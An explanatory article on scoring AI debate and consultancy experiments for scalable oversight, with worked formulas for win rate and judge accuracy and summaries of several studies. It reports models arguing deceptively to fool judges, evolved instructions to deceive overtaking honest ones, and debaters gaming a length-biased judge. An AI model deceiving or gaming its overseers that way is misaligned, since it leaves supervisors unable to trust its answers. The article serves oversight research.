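# How AI debate experiments are scored: judge accuracy, honest-side win rate and calibration

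## How debate experiments are run and what they try to measure

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or weaker model who knows less than either of them judges which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea at OpenAI as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether such a judge reaches the right answer.

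Researchers proposed debate because people train AI systems largely by judging their output, and some output is too hard to judge. A person can show a system how to label a photograph, and can recognize a good backflip even without being able to show an oddly jointed robot how to do one. On some harder tasks, a person can neither do the work nor tell whether it is good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. If the agent computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and built its paper around the most surprising one, an expert reading the paper could easily fail to notice. The supervisor could also be an AI model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for developers to use a previous-generation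 model to judge the next one during training. Researchers call the general problem of supervising work that is hard to judge *scalable oversight*.

Debate might help a judge because each debater has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument that the judge would miss. In a toy example from Irving and colleagues, two systems advise someone on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this line of argument to a claim she can assess, rather than survey every fact about both places. The approach assumes, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that holds for a given kind of question, debater and judge has to be tested.

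Debate is a little awkward to test because the experimenter must know the right answer to score the judge, but the judge must be unable to work it out alone.

### One session from start to finish

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) solved this by hiding a text from the judge. The researchers used hard questions about old science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Every reader without a time limit had answered these questions correctly, but most readers given 45 seconds with the story had got them wrong. The researchers kept two of the four options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge is almost no use because the stories are fiction, so in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

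The judge reads the question and the two answers and assigns each answer a starting probability. Two debaters, who can read the whole story, each defend one answer, assigned at random. They write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Then the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater may write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlights so that the judge knows it is verbatim. The judge asks questions, complains, and revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see. After every round the judge either stops, making the current probabilities the verdict, or takes a small penalty to continue. The judge's score rises with the probability placed on the correct answer. By the end of an average debate, the judge has seen 3.5% of the story.

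One of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues print (they picked it as an illustration, so it isn't typical) concerns a story called "The Cool War". The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the other answer is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began at 50% for the scapegoat answer and dropped to 30% after the opening statements because its defender hadn't mentioned the guns. A round later the judge admitted that the debater had mentioned them, and went up to 60%. The debater then quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99%.

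In these experiments, the *honest side* is the debater who defends the answer labelled correct, whatever that debater believes. Here, that was the debater with the scapegoat answer. The labels are not always clearly right. Debaters who had read the stories rated the official answer as no better supported than its rival about 10% of the time, so even a perfect reader would sometimes have been marked wrong.

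### Consultancy

An accuracy figure for debate means little without a baseline, so Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single consultant who argues for one answer. A coin flip decides whether the consultant is assigned the correct answer. The consultant gets twice a debater's character limit, so the judge receives as much material per round as in a debate.

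The Pashkov question also went through this procedure, with a consultant defending the wrong answer. The session lasted eleven speeches, and the judge stayed at or near 50% for most of them. At one point the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the scapegoat answer, and learned that the Cubans had been arrested with a cache of arms. The consultant never quoted the line about the invoice in the stolen car. The judge finally voted 60% for the wrong answer, remarking that evidence might be hidden. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge likewise could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

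The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the method rewards outputs that sound right. Consultancy reproduces that situation with one expert and one person who cannot check the expert's claims, and makes it harsher by ordering the expert to deceive in exactly half the sessions. The researchers chose one half so that the judge would face even odds in both procedures. No real assistant deceives exactly half the time, and a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Still, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive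 Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

With human speakers, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant but not overwhelming difference (p = 0.04). The participants were 19 people at New York University, most of them competitive debaters. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, essentially no difference.

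### Model debaters, and judges with nothing hidden from them

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the QuALITY stories and the hidden text but used language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo and versions of Claude, as the debaters and consultants. The format was more rigid. There were three rounds, and both debaters wrote simultaneously, with 150 words each per round, while a consultant had 300. A software tool checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. Consultants argued each question twice, once for each answer, so exactly half of the consultancies defended the correct answer, instead of a coin flip deciding which answer to defend. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, while model judges reached 76% and 54%. Human judges also reported their confidence,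 between 5% and 95%.

Models can argue the same question any number of times, from either side and against any opponent. Khan and colleagues used this flexibility to run two kinds of match. They measured judge accuracy in *self-play*, where two copies of one model debate each other. They used *cross-play*, where different models debate, to compare how persuasive the models were.

In both studies, the debaters are "stronger" than the judge only in that they have a document the judge lacks, so debate may look good simply because it shows the judge passages from that document. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, science and logic where everyone sees the same question and the judge is just a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy, but it gave a small advantage or none over letting the weak judge answer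 without help.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of this kind with human judges, reports a better result for debate. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading the debate. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which left judges wrong more than two times in five, and did not improve with consultancy. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

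In all the sessions described so far, the experimenter decided which answer each speaker defended, a setup called *assigned roles*. In *open roles* the speaker chooses, as the agents did in the original 2018 proposal. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued for letting even untrusted AIs pick their answer, and Kenton and colleagues then compared open and assigned versions of both procedures. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) opened the roles further by having one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic say whether it agrees. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither model has to defend a position it rejects, so the single-adviser baseline is no longer weakened by forced lying. Debate beat this fairer baseline in three of five model pairings.

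### Did the judge learn the truth, and would the truth pay?

If a judge gets 84% of sessions right, that figure is enough for someone who wants to act on the verdicts or use them as labels for a dataset, but not quite enough for someone who wants to train an AI system. In the scheme of Irving and colleagues, the debate takes place during training, and afterwards the system can answer without debating. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, so the trainer needs to know whether a system trained on that reward would tend towards telling the truth.

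*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives an example in which the judge is usually right even though the protocol gives the AI no incentive to tell the truth. In a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, the AI states whatever answer it likes, and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the AI would have earned the same reward for a false answer.

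A judge who is right only 60% of the time, with random errors, still rewards true answers more often than false ones, and over many thousands of training rounds that may be enough. Errors with a pattern are more harmful, because a system in training can learn the pattern. Kenton and colleagues observed this in 2026 when they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker, unchanging model as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When a second player attacked each solution, the judge could tell right from wrong for much longer, and the share of correct solutions stayed near its peak. The researchers still had to cap the length of the attacks. The judge favoured length, so in early runs without a cap the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time.

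Most debate experiments prompt already-trained models to play the roles and measure the judge's accuracy, without any further training. Kenton and colleagues (2024) say that this accuracy is a proxy for how well a protocol would work as a training signal. They add that their debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may make them unusually bad at lying.

### Three numbers from ten sessions

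*Judge accuracy* is the share of sessions in which the judge's final choice is the answer labelled correct. *Win rate* is the share of sessions in which the judge picks the answer that a given debater or consultant defended, so it can be computed without an answer key. *Stated confidence* is the probability the judge assigns to the chosen answer. Researchers usually check it by testing whether judgments made at, say, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

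In the ten imaginary debates below, two different models, X and Y, argue before the same judge, and each is the honest side five times.

| Session | Honest side | Judge picks | Judge's confidence | Judge right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 90% | yes |
| 2 | Y | Y | 90% | yes |
| 3 | X | X | 60% | yes |
| 4 | Y | X | 90% | no |
| 5 | X | X | 90% | yes |
| 6 | Y | Y | 60% | yes |
| 7 | X | Y | 60% | no |
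| 8 | Y | X | 60% | no |
| 9 | X | X | 60% | yes |
| 10 | Y | Y | 90% | yes |

The judge is right in seven of the ten sessions, so judge accuracy is 70%. The honest side's win rate is also 70%, because the honest side wins a debate exactly when the judge is right. X's own win rate is 60%, because it wins four times with the correct answer and twice, in sessions 4 and 8, with an incorrect one. The judge is right in three of the five sessions judged at 60% confidence, which matches the stated confidence exactly, and in four of the five judged at 90%, which looks slightly overconfident. With only five sessions at each confidence level, one different verdict would change the accuracy at that level by 20 points.

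## Judge accuracy and win rate: when they coincide and when they part

In the ten imaginary debates, judge accuracy and the honest side's win rate were both 70%. These measures are always equal when exactly one debater defends the correct answer and the judge has to pick one of the two debaters. The dishonest side's win rate is then one minus judge accuracy.

In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, for instance, human judges were right 88% of the time. Honest debaters therefore won 88% of debates and dishonest ones 12%, so reporting all three figures gives no more evidence than reporting one. Judge accuracy and honest-side win rate are not equivalent in consultancy, because in half of those sessions nobody defends the correct answer. Even in debate, they match only under conditions that real experiments sometimes don't meet.

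### What breaks the identity

The simplest case in which judge accuracy and win rate differ is a tie. Michael and colleagues let the judge end a session with a probability instead of a pick, so a judge could give each answer 50%. Suppose a judge favours the honest side in 60 of 100 debates, favours the dishonest side in 30, and stops at exactly 50% in the other ten. The two win rates are then 60% and 30%, which add up to 90% rather than 100%. Judge accuracy is 60% if a tie counts as an error, 65% if it counts as half right, and about 67% if the experimenter drops the tied debates. Khan and colleagues prevented ties by having human judges set their confidence in steps of five points on a form that did not accept 50%. A model judge can also fail to give a usable answer, although Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that this rarely happened.

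Ties can also come from judging a debate more than once. Model judges often favour whichever answer is in a certain position, so experimenters show them each transcript with the answers in both orders, and sometimes the verdict flips. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, averaged such verdicts for each scenario, which can produce a tie. They excluded ties from one of their significance tests, leaving 185 decisive trials across six pairings of models. Excluding ties is legitimate, but a win rate that includes them and an accuracy that excludes them would describe different sets of debates.

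When some labels are wrong, measured accuracy still equals the win rate of the debater defending the labelled answer, because both are scored against the same answer key. But neither now equals the win rate of the debater who is actually right. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The debater who is actually right then wins 90% of debates, but the judge's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A judge who always picked the correct answer would have a measured accuracy of only 90%.

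Researchers therefore spend a lot of effort choosing questions. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if all the untimed readers had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and its writer had marked the same answer. Elasky and colleagues surveyed benchmarks for their programming and logic experiments and found that most were either too easy for current models or noisily labelled. They chose a set of programming problems with extra test cases, which catch more wrong solutions, and a set of visual puzzles where an answer counts only if it matches a hidden grid exactly.

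Third, judge accuracy need not equal win rate when both speakers can take the same side. In the format of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposed solution, and then both speakers win or both lose. Suppose the critic agrees with the proposer on 60 of 100 problems, and the judge sides with the pair on 50 of those. The other 40 problems produce one winner each. The two speakers then collect 140 wins in 100 sessions, and we can't tell from any single win rate how often the judge was right.

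Both debaters can also be wrong. If one says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other says Melbourne, a judge who has to choose between them will be wrong, but one debater will still win. The two win rates therefore add up to 100% whether or not there is an honest side.

Under the reward scheme in the training experiments that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026, the solver and the critic can both tell the truth and the critic still loses. The judge votes eight times on each mathematical solution. The solver receives the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic receives 1 − r, apart from penalties for things like excess length. In one version of the experiments, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. If it did so and the judge rightly agreed on all eight votes, the critic would receive a reward of zero.

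The word "honest" can mislead when it refers only to the assigned answer. Carro and colleagues object that lying requires believing the claim is false, and a debater assigned the wrong answer might believe it is right. They tested four models on moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked each model about each scenario five times and took its most common answer as its belief, then dropped every scenario where a paraphrase changed at least one model's view. That left 145 of 300 scenarios. The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they held. The questions have no answer key, so the experiment can't measure judge accuracy, but it can measure win rates. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates against the other three models.

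On questions with an answer key, the sincere side is often but not always the correct side. Kenton and colleagues used the term *protagonist* for the debater whose assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The protagonist's answer was correct on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. In a hypothetical set of 100 debates on image questions, the protagonist might win 57 of the 71 where it is right and 17 of the 29 where it is wrong. The sincere side's win rate would then be 74%, but judge accuracy would be 69%, because the judge was right only in those 57 debates and in the 12 that the protagonist lost while defending a wrong answer.

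Finally, the two numbers can differ because researchers combine judgments differently. Khan and colleagues collected several human judgments for each question. Individually, 88% of the judgments on debates were correct. When they pooled the judgments on each question and gave confident judges more weight, 95% to 98% of the pooled answers were correct. The same set of judgments could therefore produce an honest-side win rate of 88% and an accuracy of 96%.

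The mix of judges matters at least as much. In 2026, Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and instructed it to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After reading the debates, it was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one. They weighted the two groups equally, so overall accuracy was 50.75%, compared with about 79% for the same model with no implanted belief. If three quarters of the judges had started from the true belief and behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been 72%. Each figure applies to a different population of judges, and none is the single correct accuracy of debate with this model. A win rate from one population therefore can't be compared with an accuracy from another.

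### The win rate of one speaker

Whether a given model wins is a separate question from whether the honest side wins. Khan and colleagues gave the definitions that later papers tend to use. A match consists of two debaters, a judge and N questions with two answers each. On question i, debater 1 defends answer aᵢ₁ and debater 2 defends aᵢ₂. Debater 1's win rate is

ω₁ = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[the judge picks aᵢ₁]

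where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run the match again with the answers exchanged and average the two win rates. If the average is above one half, debater 1 is the more persuasive of the two. Since none of this requires an answer key, the measure would still be available for questions that no human can answer.

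Calculating judge accuracy requires the answer key. One approach defines it for debate as the share of correct verdicts when two copies of the same model debate each other. For consultancy, where the judge doesn't know whether the consultant is arguing for the right or wrong answer, it averages accuracy over the two cases.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used these definitions to compare selecting for wins with selecting for judge accuracy. They evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, discarding the worse half each time. In one version, they kept instructions that beat others. In the other, they paired two sets of instructions as a team and kept those that helped the judge reach the correct answer. Both versions would select for the same thing if winning and informing the judge always went together.

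To see how they can come apart, split a speaker's record by whether it was defending the truth. Let h be its win rate when it defends the correct answer, and d its win rate when it defends an incorrect one. Exchanging the answers means that the speaker spends exactly half its sessions on each side. (A speaker who is honest more or less often needs different weights.) Its overall win rate W is then the plain average:

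W = (h + d)/2

Now count the sessions in which the judge is right. When the speaker defends the correct answer, the judge is right if the speaker wins, which happens with frequency h. When the speaker defends an incorrect answer, the judge is right if the speaker loses, which happens with frequency 1 − d. Averaging again gives judge accuracy J:

J = (h + 1 − d)/2 = 1/2 + (h − d)/2

Win rate W depends on the sum of h and d, while judge accuracy J depends on the difference, h − d. A speaker who becomes more convincing on both sides therefore raises W, but raises J only if h increases more than d. The same formulas apply to a consultant and to a debater facing a fixed opponent.

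We can check this against the ten imaginary debates. Model X won four of the five debates in which it was the honest side and two of the other five, so h = 0.8 and d = 0.4. That gives W = 0.6 and J = 0.7, which match the earlier counts. Its opponent Y had h = 0.6 and d = 0.2, so its win rate was 0.4, but J is still 0.7 because the debates are the same.

A consultant might argue 200 questions, 100 for the correct answer and 100 for the wrong one. If it convinces the judge 90 times with the correct answer and 50 times with the wrong one, its win rate is 140/200, or 70%. The judge is right in the 90 sessions where it accepts the correct answer and the 50 where it rejects the wrong one, so its accuracy is also 70%. The two figures are equal here, although they measure different things.

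If the consultant improves so that it wins 95 times with the correct answer and 75 times with the wrong one, W rises to 85%. The judge is right in only 95 + 25 = 120 sessions, so J falls to 60%, even though the consultant got better at defending the truth. Subtracting the formula for J from the formula for W gives W − J = d − 1/2. The two figures match when a speaker wins exactly half of its sessions on the wrong side, as in the first case. If it wins more than half of those, its win rate overstates how often the judge is right.

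W can also rise while J stays where it is. If better instructions take a consultant from h = 0.80 and d = 0.40 to h = 0.90 and d = 0.50, its win rate goes from 60% to 70% and judge accuracy remains at 70%. Khan and colleagues warn about this case, and for that reason advise researchers who are improving a consultant's instructions to watch its win rate. (For debaters they recommend Elo ratings, which summarise win rates against many opponents.)

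They have a second reason, which I find more persuasive than the first would be alone, to distrust accuracy as a target.

Models trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a falsehood, which lowers d and so raises judge accuracy (J). One small wording change in the consultant's instructions caused concessions on another 3% of questions. If the judge would otherwise have believed the consultant each time, that alone would add 1.5 points to judge accuracy and take 1.5 points off the consultant's win rate. Giving the dishonest debater tips on how to deceive also raised accuracy, usually because the debater then admitted that its answer was wrong. A dishonest debater that always conceded would give the judge a perfect score, but it would not help on questions where it didn't know the answer itself.

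All this assumes hard verdicts, where the judge picks one answer. The algebra also works if W is the average probability the judge gives to the speaker's answer, but J is then the average probability on the correct answer, not accuracy. A judge who puts 60% on the correct answer every time has an accuracy of 100% but an average probability of 60%.

### Self-play and the ceiling on accuracy

When a model debates a copy of itself, every debate gives it one win and one loss, so its win rate is one half however accurate the judge is. The honest copy's losses are the dishonest copy's wins, so d = 1 − h, which gives W = 1/2 and J = h. Self-play therefore can't show which of two models is more persuasive, which is why Khan and colleagues also needed cross-play.

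Outside self-play, a lopsided win rate limits how accurate the judge can be. The bound that follows is worked out here from the two formulas and does not come from a published paper. Since h + d = 2W, the gap h − d can be written either as 2W − 2d or as 2h − 2W. The smallest possible d is 0, so the gap is at most 2W. The largest possible h is 1, so the gap is also at most 2 − 2W. Half the gap is what J adds to one half, and therefore

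J ≤ 1/2 + min(W, 1 − W)

| Case | h | d | W | J | Highest J possible at this W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant before improving | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Consultant after improving | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Consultant who always wins | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-play with a good judge | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Once a consultant's win rate exceeds 50%, each additional percentage point lowers the judge's maximum possible accuracy by one point. A consultant who always wins leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, because the judge accepts every answer, true or false. When Khan and colleagues plotted judge accuracy against consultants' win rates, they added an artificial data point for this case, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate, before fitting a line. Self-play debate has no such ceiling because the win rate is always 50%. Debaters can therefore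 become more persuasive without necessarily lowering the judge's accuracy, though whether accuracy rises is an empirical question.

Debate does not in itself remove the ceiling on judge accuracy. If one debater beats a weaker opponent on both sides of every question, the judge is also right only 50% of the time. In the most one-sided match of the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran, with GPT-4-Turbo judging, a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments after criticism won 86.5% of its debates against an unassisted GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the judge can have been right in at most 63.5% of them. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, Claude's win rate was 70.5%, which allows an accuracy of up to 79.5%. GPT-4-Turbo was nevertheless the better judge in their experiments. These bounds are only maximums, and even a judge who picks winners at random has a bound of 100%, because each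 debater then wins about half the time.

### Reporting h and d

A paper on consultancy, or on debates between different models, should report h and d separately, because accuracy alone gives only the difference between them. Khan and colleagues' model judges were 54% accurate with consultancy, so h was 8 percentage points higher than d. A judge who believes nearly everything could produce that result, with h = 0.98 and d = 0.90, and so could one who is close to guessing, with h = 0.54 and d = 0.46. The first judge needs to be more sceptical, while the second needs better evidence or needs to weigh it better. If a paper gives W and J for the same sessions, with sides assigned equally, a reader can calculate h = W + J − 1/2 and d = W − J + 1/2.

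In self-play debate, one number is enough, as long as the reader knows what it measures. A small experiment from 2026 tested what happens when a judge can check a few facts, and reported the dishonest debater's win rate. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, three times each, using a page of description that the judge couldn't see. The judge, either the same model or a much smaller 8B Llama, could ask a limited number of factual questions of another model that had the description. Exactly one debater defended the answer marked correct, so the judge's accuracy is one minus the dishonest debater's win rate.

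| Questions allowed | Dishonest win rate, 70B judge | Accuracy, 70B judge | Dishonest win rate, 8B judge | Accuracy, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 18.6% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 91.2% | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 90.6% | 26.1% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 94.7% | 23.0% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |

The conversion changes how large the effect seems. With two questions allowed instead of none, the dishonest debater beat the larger judge about five times as often, and accuracy fell from 98.1% to 90.6%. Both figures describe an increase in the dishonest debater's wins from 6 to 30 out of 318 debates. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, and a judge who errs 5% of the time would judge all 39 correctly about one time in seven.

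The answer key should be treated with some caution, because a model wrote the questions and correct answers and was told to leave some genuine uncertainty. The fact-checking model also made mistakes. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but not whether there was a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the checker replied "no", which undermined the honest side. Errors like this explain about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge went wrong only after it could ask questions. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

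Because these were self-play debates, h is the accuracy in each row and d is the dishonest win rate. Neither measures how often the same model would have convinced the judge of a falsehood if no opponent had replied. That value of d can only come from consultancy sessions, and the experiment had none.

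## Whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning

Win rate can be calculated without an answer key, so a developer could reward debaters for winning even on questions that no human can answer. This only helps if debaters who win more also lead judges to the truth more often, and the formulas for W and J don't determine whether they do. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by making debaters better at winning, through selection or training, and measuring how judge accuracy changed.

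The experiments measured different kinds of accuracy. In the older ones, the researchers assigned both answers, so only the judge's verdict could be right or wrong. In most of the 2026 experiments, a model writes its own solution to a problem, and the judge's approval is its reward. The researchers measure *answer accuracy*, the share of the model's solutions that are correct. Julian Michael, a co-author of several debate studies, drew the same distinction in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said the experiments up to then had shown that a supervisor can become more accurate, but that the goal is to train models that are more accurate.

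### The 2024 tournaments

Khan and colleagues summarised the results of their cross-play matches as Elo ratings, originally a measure of chess skill. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. Equal ratings predict that each player wins 50% of the time, a lead of 100 points predicts 64% for the higher-rated player, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%.

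The experiment used 20 debaters built from four language models. Some debaters used *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the one it expects the judge to find most convincing. The second model had not read the story, so it could only choose based on how persuasive the argument looked. Each debater was rated on four matches over a set of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when higher-rated debaters debated their copies, and the correlation was strong.

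Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. In self-play, one copy of a debater defends the correct answer against another copy defending an incorrect one, so the gap between the two ratings predicts judge accuracy. For example, a gap of 200 points predicts that the honest copy wins 76% of the time. In the tournament, the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters, so the ratings predict that judges are more accurate when those debaters argue.

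This trend is encouraging, but the 20 debaters differed in more than how strongly they were optimized to persuade. The underlying language model affected a debater's rating most, and a better model probably also has better comprehension of the story. We therefore can't infer from the trend what would happen to accuracy if a developer kept optimizing a single model to win. GPT-4-Turbo both picked the arguments in best-of-N sampling and judged the debates, but stronger debaters still led to higher accuracy when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged instead.

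Kenton and colleagues tested the trend on a wider range of questions later in 2024. Judges were again more accurate when debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller, and it was unclear on tasks that didn't involve a text hidden from the judge.

All these judges were language models. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues saw only highly optimised debaters, so the study did not test whether people also become more accurate as debaters improve. A trend found with one kind of judge may not hold for the other, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but mostly did not help weaker models.

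### Is the decline in consultancy just arithmetic?

Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend for consultants. When the researchers picked the most persuasive response from larger sets of samples, consultants won more often and judges became less accurate. Consultants defending wrong answers gained the most. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for true answers, while searching through many samples gives them a chance to find deceptive arguments for false ones.

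Michael pointed out in his talk that this comparison has a problem because the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. At that win rate, judge accuracy can be at most 60%, and the measured accuracy was 54%. If the 90% and the 54% describe the same consultants, the judge believed them 94% of the time when they were right and 86% of the time when they were wrong.

The falling ceiling doesn't force accuracy down if the judge started well below it, but the judge can still lose accuracy just by agreeing more. Suppose the odds of a judge believing the consultant are always 2.25 times as high for a correct answer as for an incorrect one. If this judge believes half of the answers, it believes 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones, so it is 60% accurate. If it comes to believe 90% of the answers, the same ratio of odds gives about 93.5% and 86.5%, and accuracy falls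 to 53.5%. The consultants have become more convincing in general, not better at lying in particular. Accuracy falls because the judge already believed more of the correct answers, so its belief in the incorrect ones had more room to grow.

A credulous judge could therefore account for a large part of the decline, perhaps most of it. Testing this would require the consultants' win rates on each side at every level of optimisation, or a judge who is less agreeable at the start.

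### Training a debater against a more sceptical judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with their consultant 72% of the time, even before they had trained the consultant to persuade. They therefore trained the judge further on human verdicts from the two earlier QuALITY studies, so that it would agree with a consultant about half the time.

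The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the judge. It first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, and then practised against itself. On each of its turns, the debater being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and the software played out the rest of the debate from each one. The software scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, without using the answer key, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely.

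After training, the model's win rate against an average opponent from the same training run rose from 31% to 67%, and it won 82.5% of debates against the version trained only by imitation. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). An earlier attempt to train debaters, in 2023, did not significantly raise judge accuracy.

A gain of four percentage points in judge accuracy is small given how much better the model became at winning. Winning 82.5% of debates against an earlier version of itself corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. If judge accuracy rose from 75% to 79% (illustrative values around the reported average of 77%), the gap between the honest and dishonest copies grew by only about 40 Elo points. On these numbers, most of what the model learned made it more convincing whichever answer it defended.

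Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge believed the consultant 36% of the time before this training and about half the time after it. Judge accuracy showed no trend, whereas it had declined with the more credulous judge. The ceiling that the consultant's win rate sets on accuracy can't explain the lack of a trend, because a win rate of 36% allows an accuracy of up to 86%, and a win rate of 50% allows 100%. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the consultant's win rate rose by 14 points both when it argued for correct answers (from 54% to 68%) and when it argued for incorrect ones (from 18% to 32%).

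Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy to see what debate adds. *Ensembled consultancy* runs two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and averages the judge's verdicts. In *double consultancy*, the judge sees both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

| Procedure | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
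|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, without replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage here therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases, and little came from rebuttal, the mechanism Irving and colleagues expected to make debate work. Judges were as accurate in one-round debates, where neither side could reply to the other, as in two-round ones.

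Still, accuracy improved with training in debate but not in double consultancy. All three kinds of consultancy used the same consultant, which had practised alone. By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. Almost everything a fully trained consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. When GPT-4o judged instead, it mostly agreed with the original judge about which debaters were more persuasive (their win rates had a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultants may therefore have been learning the quirks of one judge.

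Reedi and colleagues found a much stronger relationship in 2025, when they evolved debating instructions instead of training a model. For one small model, the correlation between Elo rating and judge accuracy on held-out questions was 0.892, but the test had only ten questions. As a control, the researchers also kept a category of deliberately bad instructions, such as telling the debater to use incoherent arguments. Debaters who argue incoherently lose and give the judge nothing useful, so including them makes a correlation look stronger. Among the serious categories, instructions based on logic and data led for most of the run, but instructions to deceive overtook them in the last two generations.

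### Rewarding a model for convincing a weaker judge

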